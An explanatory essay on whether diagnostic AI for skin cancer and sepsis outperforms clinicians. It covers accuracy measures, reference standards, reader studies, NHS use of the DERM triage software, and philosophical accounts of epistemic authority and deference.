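# Medical AI that outperforms clinicians on skin cancer and sepsis, and whether accuracy makes it an epistemic authority

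## What it means to outperform a clinician, and what an epistemic authority is

Diagnostic AI is software that uses patient data, such as a photograph of a mole or a night of vital signs, to produce a diagnosis or an estimate of risk. Engineers fit a model to thousands of past cases with known answers, rather than writing rules by hand, and then test it on cases they held back. Skin cancer and sepsis are two of its best-known uses. In 2017, Andre Esteva and colleagues reported that a neural network classified images of skin lesions about as well as dermatologists. Other groups have built models meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, hours before staff would recognise it.

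Patients routinely believe what a doctor tells them without being able to check it, and most people think this is reasonable because the doctor is better placed to know. If software is right more often than the doctor, should the doctor believe it in the same way? Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, starts from the premise that AI systems "increasingly outperform human experts" and asks when it is rational to defer to them. But "outperform" covers several quite different findings, and philosophers disagree about what deferring to a better-placed source involves.

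### Measuring accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom a test clears. Neither means much without the other, since a test that flags everybody has perfect sensitivity and is useless. An early definition of sepsis had a milder version of this problem. It required an infection plus at least two of four signs of inflammation, based on temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white cell count. Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016), in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*, cite intensive care data from Australia and New Zealand in which seven of every eight patients with infection and new organ failure showed at least two of the signs. That is fairly sensitive, although Singer and colleagues count the missing eighth against the definition. But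 the signs are unspecific, because many hospital patients show two of them and never develop an infection.

Most models output a score, and somebody has to pick the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but also raises more false alarms. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, trained sepsis models on intensive care records from a Boston hospital. They scored each patient every hour and set the threshold to reach 85% sensitivity in the training data. One of their models was a modified Cox regression, a standard statistical method for predicting when an event will happen. On patients held back for testing, it had a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 54.5%, which means it raised a false alarm in almost half of the hours when sepsis was not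 imminent.

Because the threshold is a choice, researchers also report the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on it. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every possible threshold. The Cox model's AUC of 0.80 is evidently compatible with a great many false alarms, even though it sounds respectable. A clinician who answers yes or no supplies only one point, a single sensitivity and a single specificity, and researchers often check whether her point falls below the model's curve. If it does, the model would have beaten her at some threshold, but not necessarily one that a clinic would use.

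A patient with a positive result wants to know how likely she is to have the disease. This probability is the positive predictive value, the share of people with positive results who have the disease. It depends on the prevalence, or how common the disease is among the people tested.

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

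A test's positive predictive value is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms. It depends on how common the disease is, even when the test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 90% of its alarms are correct when half the people tested have the disease. That falls to 50% when one person in ten has it, and to about 8% when one in a hundred does.

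The Cox model of Cohen and colleagues classed 55.3% of all hours correctly. Together with its sensitivity and specificity, this overall accuracy implies that only two or three hours in every hundred fell shortly before an onset of sepsis, and that roughly one alarm in twenty was right. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here too, because a model that never raised an alarm would have scored about 97%.

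### Three claims in one word

The easiest way to compare a system with clinicians is a reader study, in which both judge the same stored cases and the correct answers are already known. But the organisers choose the mix of cases, and results from a set in which half the lesions are cancers are a poor guide to predictive value in a clinic where one in a hundred is. Without the patient present, the clinicians also cannot feel the lesion, ask how long it has been there or compare it with the moles around it. Some stored-case studies add external validation, which means testing the model on patients from places that did not supply its training data. This guards against a model that relies on patterns specific to one hospital, but it still tests the model only on stored cases.

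A claim about live care concerns how staff perform with the tool switched on. It usually compares clinicians who have the system with clinicians who don't, rather than comparing the system with clinicians. The result therefore depends on whether anyone looks at the output, when it arrives, and what staff had already worked out. For example, a sepsis alarm that sounds an hour after a nurse has sent off blood cultures adds nothing, even if it is correct.

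A tool improves patient outcomes only if acting on its output leads to fewer deaths, less disability or fewer needless operations. Singer and colleagues write only that prompt management of sepsis "may improve outcomes", and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary antibiotics. A tool that finds more melanomas may also find some that would never have harmed the patient.

A system can outperform clinicians on stored cases without improving care, and it can detect a disease better without saving lives. Lange's medical example is software that reads X-rays, MRI and CT scans, in some cases more accurately than doctors. This is a claim about accuracy in reading images, and it leaves open whether the software improves care or saves lives.

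### What counts as the right answer

All of these measures depend on knowing which patients are sick. The reference standard is what a study counts as the right answer, such as a biopsy result for skin cancer or a formal definition for sepsis, and its quality differs greatly between the two diseases.

For skin cancer the standard is normally a biopsy, in which a doctor removes some or all of the lesion and a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope. This is strong evidence because it concerns the tissue itself rather than a photograph of the surface, but it is fallible. *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017) measured how accurately and consistently pathologists in ten US states read 240 skin biopsies. Vogt, in *certain melanomas are often misdiagnosed*, quotes its conclusion that diagnoses ranging from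 moderately dysplastic naevi (moles with somewhat abnormal cells) to early invasive melanoma were "neither reproducible nor accurate". If a classifier contradicts the pathology report on such a lesion, the classifier may be right, but the study testing it will still record an error.

Sepsis can't be confirmed by biopsy, and it has no other gold standard test. The current definition, known as Sepsis-3, is "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". It comes from a paper by Singer and colleagues, a task force of 19 specialists, and *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* for 2024 still use the same wording. The task force acknowledged that no clinical measure captures a dysregulated response, so researchers use proxies.

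The proxy for organ dysfunction is a rise of at least two points in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 using measurements such as blood pressure, platelet count and level of consciousness. Patients with suspected infection and a score of two or more have roughly a 10% risk of dying in hospital. Researchers identify suspected infection from records showing that a patient had a body fluid sample taken for culture and received antibiotics. The antibiotics must follow the sample within 72 hours, or the sample must follow the antibiotics within 24 hours. The rise in SOFA must occur within a window that can extend from 48 hours before the suspicion of infection to 24 hours after it.

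This makes the correct label depend partly on what the clinicians themselves did. A patient whom nobody suspected of infection cannot count as septic, however ill she was, so a model's alert for her counts as a false alarm. Laboratory results do not reliably identify sepsis either, since cultures are positive in only 30% to 40% of cases.

Sepsis-3 also does not define when sepsis begins, and a prediction model needs a defined onset. Cohen and colleagues found three rules in use for setting it: the hour when the SOFA score has risen by two, the hour when clinicians first suspected infection, or the earlier of the two. *Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit*, for example, uses the rise in SOFA, while *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* uses the suspicion of infection. In the same Boston database, the number of admissions with sepsis ranged from 867 to 2,178, depending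 on the rule and its time window. Changing the rule moved a model's AUC by up to 6 percentage points, while the best model under any one rule led the others by 1 to 5. The weakest model under the most favourable rule had a higher AUC (0.844) than the strongest model under the least favourable one (0.829).

Much of that gap arose because the rules left different patients in the study. Cohen and colleagues excluded patients who became septic within four hours of reaching intensive care, which removed more patients under the rule that dated onset earliest. When they applied the same strict exclusion to every rule, the differences shrank. Readers still need to know how a study dated onset to interpret "six hours before onset."

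The SOFA score used to define sepsis has also changed. In October 2025, Ranzani, Singer and colleagues published its first update in 30 years, *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, using data from 1,319 intensive care units in nine countries. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, applied both versions to 74,615 intensive care patients with suspected infection. The versions agreed on who had sepsis in 89.6% of cases. Another 6.8% of patients had sepsis only under the new score, and 3.5% only under the old one. Both groups died in intensive care more often (9.2% and 8.3%, respectively) than patients whom neither version counted as septic (6.7%). For about one patient in ten, whether they count as having sepsis therefore depends on which version of the score a study uses.

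### Authorities and experts

If a system is more accurate than a clinician on some question, by a standard everyone accepts, does that make it an epistemic authority? An epistemic authority is a source so much better placed than you on a matter that its verdict should carry special weight in what you believe. Much of the current debate goes back to the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, in which she describes an authority as someone who does what you would do if you were more conscientious, or better at getting to the truth. McMyler's *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power* quotes her idea that such a person can "stand in for me" in the search for truth.

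Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, restates two conditions, either of which can justify treating someone as an epistemic authority. You may conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach a true belief by believing what the authority believes than by working the matter out yourself. Or you may judge that a belief taken from the authority is more likely to survive your later reflection. Both conditions depend on your judgement about the source, so a dermatologist would need grounds, such as having studied the trials, for thinking that a classifier outperforms her.

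*Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) defines authority as a relation. A is a recognised authority for a person S, in a domain, at a time and with respect to some epistemic good such as true belief or understanding, if two conditions hold. First, S correctly believes that A is able and prepared to help her reach her goals there. Second, A has that ability because A is in a substantially better position than S.

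Several of those clauses matter in a hospital. "Substantially" rules out narrow leads. In Jäger's example, a source that is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. "Truly believes" requires the source to be superior and S to recognise it. A hospital therefore can't make a bad alarm an authority by trusting it, although it could on the purely subjective accounts some philosophers defend, which require only the belief. Because authority is relative to S, one classifier might be an authority for a family doctor but not for a melanoma specialist. Nor does software that is an authority for a dermatologist have to be one for her patient, who may recognise her as an authority without ever having heard of the software. Authority can also lapse. Jäger borrows a case from Zagzebski in which a previously sound doctor tells you to take 4,000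 pills a day, and notes that you should then stop treating her as your medical authority.

The clause in Jäger's definition that is hardest to apply to software is "able and prepared to help". Jäger grants that people speak of instruments and theories as having authority, but thinks the authority of persons is arguably more basic. Lange still adopts the definition and argues that some AI systems could meet it, provided that authority rests on reliability and a superior position and does not require beliefs or an intention to communicate.

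On Alvin Goldman's account, which Jäger calls the most influential, an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a domain than most people do, and the absolute number of true beliefs must be very substantial. Expertise therefore involves passing a threshold that, unlike authority, doesn't depend on who is asking. A grandmother who explains to a child how fish breathe is an authority for that child without being an expert on fish. On Jäger's definition, an expert who cannot or will not help you is not an authority for you. A dermatologist likewise remains an expert when a classifier becomes better than her at sorting photographs, because she still knows a great deal about skin. But Brown (2024), in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, argues that the expertise of health professionals is likely to fall short in a number of ways.

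### Two ways of deferring

Preemption means letting an authority's verdict replace your own reasons instead of adding to them. Zagzebski took the structure from the philosopher Joseph Raz's similar account of political authority. Jäger splits the view into two demands: that you adopt the authority's belief at the authority's level of confidence, and that the fact that the authority holds it replaces your own reasons. A dermatologist who defers in this way may still notice that a mole is small, even and unchanged for years, but once the system has flagged it, she stops using those observations to judge whether it is melanoma. She does the same when the system agrees with her. The main defence of the view is the track-record argument that following the better source outright gives you the best chance of being right.

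On the total evidence view, an authority's verdict is strong evidence to be weighed with your own reasons. Jennifer Lackey, whose position Brown sets out, thinks of the expert as an advisor and holds that nobody should entirely screen off her own reasons, however good the expert. Lange's version for AI treats the output as a "contributory reason". The verdict can carry so much weight that this view and preemption will often lead to the same belief. The predictive value formula roughly illustrates how they differ, if the dermatologist replaces prevalence with her own estimate from the look and history of the mole. Suppose the system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If she thought a mole 1% likely to be melanoma, a flag raises her estimate to about 8%; if she thought it 50% likely, a flag raises it to 90%. If she preempted instead, she would be equally confident about both moles, provided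 the system gave them the same score. This calculation works only if her reasons are independent of the system's, because if both are responding to the same dark patch, she has counted it twice.

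## Skin cancer classifiers against dermatologists in image tests

Most claims that software outperforms dermatologists come from reader studies of one kind of program, convolutional neural networks that sort pictures of skin lesions. Some of the pictures are ordinary photographs, and others are dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a handheld magnifier with lighting that shows structures below the skin's surface.

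### How a network learns to sort lesions

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers recording the colour and brightness of each pixel. The network passes small filters across this grid. Each filter is a patch of adjustable numbers, called weights, and produces a high value wherever the image resembles its pattern. Filters in the first layer typically respond to edges and spots of colour. Filters in later layers work on the output of earlier ones, so they can respond to larger structures, such as a ragged border. The final layer converts the resulting values into a probability for each disease.

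The network learns its filters from images with known diagnoses, without anyone designing them. For each training image, a program measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct label. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many thousands of images, the network usually gives sensible probabilities for lesions that were not in its training data.

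In *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) took a Google network already trained to recognise 1,000 categories of object from about 1.28 million photographs, removed its final layer and retrained it on images of skin. This is called transfer learning, and it works because filters for edges and textures learned from other objects are also useful for classifying moles. They used 127,463 of their 129,450 skin images for training and validation. Rotating, cropping and flipping the training images multiplied their number by 720, which helps make the network's classifications less dependent on a lesion's orientation.

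The network learned 757 narrow disease classes rather than just "benign" and "malignant". To get the probability of melanoma, Esteva and colleagues added up the probabilities of its subtypes:

$$P(\text{melanoma}) = \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{melanoma subtypes}} P(s)$$

Dermatologists had labelled many of the training images without a biopsy. A network trained on such labels can still outperform those dermatologists, because their occasional errors partly cancel out over thousands of examples. But it will also learn any mistake they make consistently. Esteva and colleagues used only lesions with biopsy results for their main comparison.

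### The founding reader studies

That comparison had three parts. In the first, 25 dermatologists looked at 135 photographs of keratinocyte carcinomas, the most common skin cancers, and seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless growths. In the second, 22 dermatologists looked at 130 photographs of melanomas and ordinary moles. In the third, 21 dermatologists looked at 111 dermoscopic images of the same two conditions. For each image, the dermatologists said whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion, or reassure the patient. The network's AUC was above 0.91 in all three parts, and most of the dermatologists scored below its ROC curve.

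The tests were small. The photographs of moles and melanomas included only 33 melanomas, so each one changed the measured sensitivity by about three percentage points. Melanomas were also overrepresented, making up 64% of the dermoscopic images that the dermatologists saw but only 9% of the 1,010 biopsied dermoscopic images that Esteva and colleagues had available. Outsiders could not repeat the work because the team released neither its training images nor its test images, an objection raised in *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network*.

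Haenssle and colleagues (2018), in *Man against machine*, asked 58 dermatologists, including 30 experts, to classify 100 lesions twice. With only the dermoscopic image, the dermatologists averaged a sensitivity of 86.6% and a specificity of 71.3%. With clinical information and further images, their sensitivity rose to 88.9% and their specificity to 75.7%, but only the gain in specificity was statistically significant. The network received only the dermoscopic image, and its specificity was 82.5% at either of the dermatologists' average sensitivities. The extra information cut the network's lead in specificity from about 11 points to about 7.

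Haenssle and colleagues also reported an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.79 for the dermatologists, but this comparison is not entirely fair to the dermatologists. Their figure equals the average of their sensitivity and specificity, (0.866 + 0.713) / 2, which is the area under straight lines joining a single point to the corners of the plot. A full curve through the same point would normally bow outwards and enclose a larger area. Comparing specificities at equal sensitivity avoids this problem, and the network still performs better.

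A year later, Brinker, Hekler and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning outperformed 136 of 157 dermatologists*, tested a network trained only on 12,378 open-source images. Dermatologists from 12 German university hospitals judged 100 dermoscopic images of melanomas and moles. Salinas, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, report that the dermatologists averaged 74.1% sensitivity and 60.0% specificity. At the same sensitivity, the network reached 86.5% specificity. Of the 157 dermatologists, 56.1% were residents, doctors still training in the specialty.

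Averaging also exaggerates the classifier's advantage when readers differ as much as these did, with sensitivities from 40% to 100%. If two dermatologists are equally skilled, but one biopsies at the slightest doubt while the other waits for clear signs, both lie on the same curve, yet the midpoint between them falls below it. The count of 136 individuals is better evidence than the averages because it doesn't have this problem.

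*Comparing artificial intelligence algorithms* (2019) describes the public benchmark that the German team then made from the test images and the dermatologists' answers. Other groups could now claim to outperform dermatologists without recruiting any. In *AI outperformed every dermatologist in dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, Pham, Luong and colleagues (2021) reported a classifier that did better than the stored answers of the same 157 dermatologists. The classifier is an advance over the earlier network, but the comparison adds no new evidence about how good dermatologists are.

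The largest of the early studies, *Comparison of the accuracy of human readers versus machine-learning algorithms* (Tschandl, Codella and colleagues, 2019), compared 511 readers from 63 countries with 139 algorithms from 77 laboratories. The task was to assign each dermoscopic image to one of seven diagnostic categories. Readers received the images in batches of 30 and averaged 17.9 correct answers per batch, while the algorithms averaged 19.9. The 27 experts with more than ten years' experience averaged 18.8, and the three best algorithms averaged 25.4. This second gap is much wider partly because it compares the average expert with only the best three of the 139 algorithms.

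Some of the test images came from places that had supplied no training images, including clinics in Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina. The experts trailed the top three algorithms by only 3.6% on these images, compared with 11.4% on images from sources that had supplied training images. So a large part of the algorithms' advantage depended on the test images resembling the training data.

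Diseases missing from the training data are even harder for classifiers. A network divides its probability among the classes it has learned, so it tends to label an unfamiliar condition as one of them. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, reported a later challenge that included such conditions. According to figures extracted by Salinas and colleagues, the algorithms were more accurate than 18 experts on melanoma (70% against 62%), but far less accurate on the conditions missing from the training data (1% against 26%).

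### Against generalists and against experts

Salinas and colleagues searched for studies up to August 2022 and found 53 comparisons of AI with clinicians on skin lesions. They pooled 19 of these, all of which used dermoscopic images and a two-way choice such as benign or malignant. The size of AI's lead over clinicians depends heavily on who the clinicians are.

| Clinicians in the comparison | Studies | AI sensitivity | AI specificity | Clinicians' sensitivity | Clinicians' specificity |
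|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 5 | 92.5% | 66.5% | 64.6% | 72.8% |
| Non-expert dermatologists | 14 | 85.4% | 78.5% | 76.4% | 67.1% |
| Expert dermatologists | 16 | 86.3% | 78.4% | 84.2% | 74.4% |

If 1,000 lesions included 100 cancers, the pooled rates imply that expert dermatologists would catch about 84 of the cancers and raise about 230 false alarms, while the AI would catch 86 and raise 194. The difference is statistically significant, but Salinas and colleagues call the two "clinically comparable", which seems right. Compared with generalists, the AI would catch about 28 more cancers but raise 57 more false alarms. Most people would accept the extra false alarms, but some of the added sensitivity comes from a lower threshold. All the generalist studies also used a test set from the same source as the training data, the condition that favoured the algorithms in Tschandl and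 colleagues' study.

Jäger requires an epistemic authority to have a substantial lead and excludes narrow ones. On stored dermoscopic images, the networks plausibly have a substantial lead over a family doctor, but their lead over experts looks more like the narrow kind.

AI outperformed clinicians more often with dermoscopic images than with ordinary photographs. Among the 31 studies that used only dermoscopic images, AI did better than clinicians in 19 and specialists did better in three. Among the 14 that used only ordinary photographs, AI did better in six and clinicians in four. Dermoscopic images are more uniform because the instrument fixes the lighting and distance, so what a network learns from some images applies better to others.

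Weaknesses in the 53 studies limit how far these totals can be trusted. Only three studies were prospective, meaning that researchers planned the comparison before collecting the cases, and only 14 tested the algorithm on an outside dataset. Salinas and colleagues add that at least half drew on the same few image collections, which underrepresent some ethnic groups and skin types.

Both reference standards used in these studies have drawbacks. In 22 studies a biopsy confirmed every diagnosis, but doctors don't biopsy moles that look plainly harmless, so those test sets contain only lesions that a doctor already found suspicious. Another 27 studies included lesions diagnosed by expert consensus, which brings in ordinary moles but treats the experts' opinion as the correct answer.

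### PanDerm and the models of 2025 and 2026

The networks in these studies each learned a single task from labelled images. Newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of data and then adapted to many tasks. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, built one called PanDerm from more than two million images of skin disease, drawn from 11 clinical institutions and covering four kinds of imaging. PanDerm's initial training was self-supervised, which means that it learned from images without diagnoses attached, so experts did not have to label them all. Such models typically learn by predicting parts of an image from the rest.

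The most informative test of PanDerm against doctors so far appeared in *JAMA Dermatology* in 2026. Anriot and colleagues gave 1,117 cases to 652 physicians between March 2023 and August 2025, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. Each case included the patient's details, the lesion's history, a photograph and a dermoscopic image. The researchers deliberately included rare and difficult lesions and kept the uneven picture quality of routine practice. The main task was to choose among nine diagnostic categories.

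Physicians averaged 65.9% accuracy, compared with 56.7% for an older convolutional network and 72.2% for a version of PanDerm that used only the dermoscopic image. This version was more accurate than physicians with less than three years' experience of dermoscopy and matched those with three to ten years. Experts with more than ten years' experience scored 74.2%, which was slightly higher than PanDerm but a statistically significant difference.

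PanDerm outperformed the physicians on the simpler task of classifying lesions as benign or malignant. Its AUC was 0.91, against 0.78 for the physicians' consensus, and it correctly classified 94% of benign lesions, compared with 65% for physicians. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82. This and the 94% specificity imply a sensitivity of about 70%, so at that threshold it missed roughly three in ten malignant lesions. The same calculation gives about 65% for the physicians as a group, but the experts had the highest sensitivity of all. A clinic most concerned about missed cancers would want a lower threshold, which would reduce specificity.

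PanDerm is clearly better than the networks of 2017 to 2019. The older network's poor results suggest that early networks, which outperformed dermatologists on melanomas and moles, did not do as well on a realistic range of lesions. But the cases were harder than those in a typical clinic, which may have helped the experts, since long experience should matter most for rare diseases.

### What a picture leaves out

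Unlike someone judging a stored image, a dermatologist in a clinic can touch a lesion, light it from the side, compare it with neighbouring moles, and ask about the patient's history, including melanoma in the family. A mole that differs from all the others is more worrying than the same mole on someone who has twenty like it. Very few of the algorithms that Salinas and colleagues reviewed used any of this kind of information, and most of the clinicians tested against them didn't get it either.

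*Assessment of deep neural networks* (Han, Moon and colleagues, 2020) compared an algorithm with two groups of doctors. The algorithm performed about as well as 44 dermatologists who diagnosed lesions from pictures, but worse than the first clinical impressions of 65 attending physicians. The physicians had a sensitivity of 70.2% and a specificity of 95.6%, against 62.7% and 90.0% for the algorithm. Of the lesions the physicians called malignant, 68.1% were malignant, compared with 45.4% for the algorithm. The two tasks also differed in that one required a specific diagnosis and the other only a judgment of benign or malignant. Still, the result is what you would expect if pictures leave out some of the information doctors use in the clinic.

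Waiting also provides diagnostic information. Salinas and colleagues list a study in which Winkler and colleagues ran a commercial network on early images of lesions and then on follow-up images. The network's sensitivity rose from 25.4% to 44.1% with no change in specificity. A doctor who is unsure can wait and photograph the mole again, refer the patient to a colleague, or take a biopsy. In many reader studies, however, doctors must give a diagnosis on the spot, so those with justified doubt have to guess and are scored on the guess.

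Haenssle and colleagues addressed several of these complaints in their second study, *Man against machine reloaded* (2020). It covered a broad range of skin cancers and benign lesions, and gave 96 dermatologists close-up photographs and written case information as well as dermoscopic images. It also recorded what the dermatologists would do about each lesion. With the full information, their diagnoses had a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 82.4%, compared with 95% and 76.7% for the network, a product already on the market. The network was more sensitive and the dermatologists were more specific, so the result was close to a draw, whereas the network had clearly won in 2018.

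Defenders of reader studies rightly point out that hundreds of doctors can judge the same picture but can't all examine the same patient. Without shared cases, it is hard to separate a doctor's skill from the luck of which patients they saw. The test also closely resembles some dermatologists' routine work. In store-and-forward teledermatology, a clinic sends images and notes to a specialist who never meets the patient, and Haenssle and colleagues modelled their second study on that service.

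Another reply is that engineers can give the missing information to the machine. In a study by Tognetti and colleagues that Salinas and colleagues include, adding clinical data to a network raised its AUC from 0.866 to 0.903. A network that Yu and colleagues trained on series of images identified 60.7% of melanomas at the first follow-up, compared with 32.7% for clinicians. But more information doesn't always help. When Anriot and colleagues tested a version of PanDerm that also received clinical photographs and patient details, its accuracy was 66.3%, about six points lower than with the dermoscopic image alone. Doctors in Haenssle and colleagues' studies improved when they learned more about the patient, so software that can't reliably do the same lacks part of the skill.

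None of these replies supports the broader claims that people have based on image tests. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, cite papers by Nagendran, Drogt, Aggarwal and their colleagues as reporting that claims of AI outperforming clinicians are overstated. They add that the threat to clinicians' authority might therefore be "only theoretical". For skin cancer, the overstatement is often in the wording more than in the data. In 2018, Haenssle and colleagues showed that, on 100 stored images, a network had higher specificity than dermatologists at the same sensitivity. Medical Xpress' *Man against machine* (2018) announced that "AI is better than dermatologists at diagnosing skin cancer". An accurate headline would have needed to mention that the comparison used images, and it could usefully have specified which dermatologists took part.

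Researchers have since tested some of these systems on patients. *Comparison of humans versus mobile phone-powered artificial intelligence* describes a secondary-care trial of two algorithms running on phones with a simple optical attachment. One of the algorithms had already been tested in a large online reader study.

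## Skin cancer AI in clinics and across skin tones

Menzies and colleagues published that phone trial in 2023. Their patients had come to specialist clinics with suspicious pigmented lesions. The algorithm from the online reader study did worse than the specialists, while the other algorithm roughly matched them.

Other prospective studies found high sensitivity but also many false alarms. In the PROVE-AI study, Marchetti and colleagues (2023) set an open-source algorithm's threshold in advance, aiming to catch 95% of melanomas, then ran it on lesions that dermatologists had already decided to biopsy. It met the target but also flagged most of the lesions that weren't melanoma. Heinlein and colleagues (2024) tested the same algorithm at eight German hospitals, where it was more sensitive and less specific than the dermatologists. In a randomised trial by Han and colleagues (2022), trainee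 doctors who saw an algorithm's suggestions diagnosed more accurately than those who worked alone, and the least experienced gained most.

In all of these studies, doctors still made the decisions about patients' care, but in England software now makes one of those decisions by itself.

### What DERM may decide

The software is DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics and used mainly to sort urgent referrals. NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and technologies to use, reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) that UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those turn out to be cancer.

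A GP first refers the patient to a photography clinic. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) describes what happens there. A clinical photographer or healthcare assistant records the patient's history and consent, and checks that DERM can assess the lesion. DERM can't assess some lesions, including those that are under a nail, on the palms or soles, covered by hair or tattoos, or too large for the lens. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible, and a dermatologist assesses those instead.

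The staff member photographs each eligible lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens, then uploads the picture. DERM returns one of seven labels: melanoma, two other skin cancers, three conditions that are precancerous or need watching, or benign. It gives the most serious label whose threshold the lesion crosses, even when a harmless diagnosis is more likely. If all the patient's lesions get the benign label, she can leave the urgent pathway with advice to seek help if anything changes. If any lesion gets another label, a dermatologist looks at the images and decides what to do.

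DERM can therefore close a case only by clearing the patient. It can't order a biopsy, and a cancer label only sends the patient to a dermatologist. Some hospitals also have a dermatologist check the patients DERM would discharge, a "second read" that autonomous use omits.

NICE's August 2024 draft, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, called for more research before the NHS used DERM at all. The final guidance of May 2025 allows hospitals to use it for three years, on condition that Skin Analytics gathers the missing evidence. Hospitals must monitor DERM's accuracy, and a health professional must review the results of people with black or brown skin. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* says that hospitals should consider starting with a second read for everyone and can move to autonomous use once they have "local confidence" in how the service runs.

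Kerasidou and Kerasidou cite NICE's decision as a sign that people still think of AI as epistemically comparable to health professionals. "Comparable" is accurate, because the committee found no evidence that DERM is less sensitive than dermatologists but did not find that it outperforms them. The committee was also looking at a service with long waits and too few consultants. On Jäger's definition, a system that only matches a dermatologist is not an authority for that dermatologist, because it lacks a substantial lead. A hospital can still have good reason to let the system discharge patients, just as it might let a second dermatologist do so.

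### How accurate it has been in service

Marsden, Kemos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*, studied DERM within a teledermatology service. NICE reports a sensitivity of 94.0% for DERM and 97.0% for the dermatologists, with specificities of 73.3% and 71.9%. An earlier study, DERM-003, compared DERM with dermatologists who saw the patient in person. DERM was slightly more sensitive (96.0% against 93.8%) but far less specific (45.0% against 77.4%). Neither study tested formally for equivalence. The first included few cancers, so DERM's true sensitivity there could plausibly have been anywhere from 85% to 98%. DERM-003 used one dermatologist's opinion as the reference standard for lesions without a biopsy.

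Thomas and colleagues, some of whom work for Skin Analytics, followed 14,500 cases from routine use of the company's software at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk between July 2021 and October 2022. The company updated the software partway through. The later version labelled 246 of 248 cancers as cancer and the other two as precancer, which still sent them to a dermatologist. It cleared 70% to 73% of benign lesions, compared with 41% to 49% for the earlier version.

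During this period, a dermatologist working with the company checked every discharge that DERM proposed. With the earlier version, the dermatologists overturned 583 of 1,561 discharges, and 12 of those patients had cancer. With the later version, they overturned 734 of 1,783 and found no cancers. The researchers took this as sufficient evidence for dropping the dermatologist's check.

Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in a commentary on *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, doubt the reported zero. After the new version of DERM was introduced, the share of all cases with a recorded cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. New software can't change how many patients have cancer, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that many of the later patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its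 result and were counted as healthy. They also object that DERM never assessed a quarter of the cases, that the reasons weren't broken down, and that the benign specificity leaves out atypical moles, which are the hardest to tell from melanoma. In Birmingham, the later version cleared only about 40% of those moles.

*Response*, written from the company's side, called the point about missing results "partially correct" but said it did not substantially undermine the findings. It cited more than 1,100 confirmed cancers in the study and a later internal report on about 30,000 lesions. That is a fair defence of the overall sensitivity, which rests mostly on the earlier version and its more complete records. It is weaker support for the claim that second readers found nothing, since any unfinished biopsies among those 734 patients could change that result. Faster biopsies also wouldn't reveal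 cancers that both DERM and the reader missed, because patients cleared by both normally have no biopsy. Those cancers come to light only if the patient returns, and Thomas and colleagues counted returns within six months.

In a newer study, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, NHS dermatologists Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) analysed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at their trust in Greater Manchester, starting in November 2024. Among lesions with a biopsy result, DERM had higher sensitivity than the dermatologists (95.3% vs 88.5%). Its specificity was lower (21% vs 61%), and it named the exact diagnosis less often (28.6% of cases vs 61.6%).

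The dermatologists' 88.5% counts only the first diagnosis on the biopsy form, and they had sent every one of those lesions for biopsy, so in practice they missed none. DERM's 21% excludes the plainly harmless lesions that nobody biopsied, which should be the easiest for it to clear. DERM does poorly on exact diagnosis partly by design, because it reports the most serious plausible diagnosis. But a clinician who reads "melanoma" on the screen may not know that, and Earnshaw and colleagues suggest showing broader categories such as "malignant" and "benign" instead.

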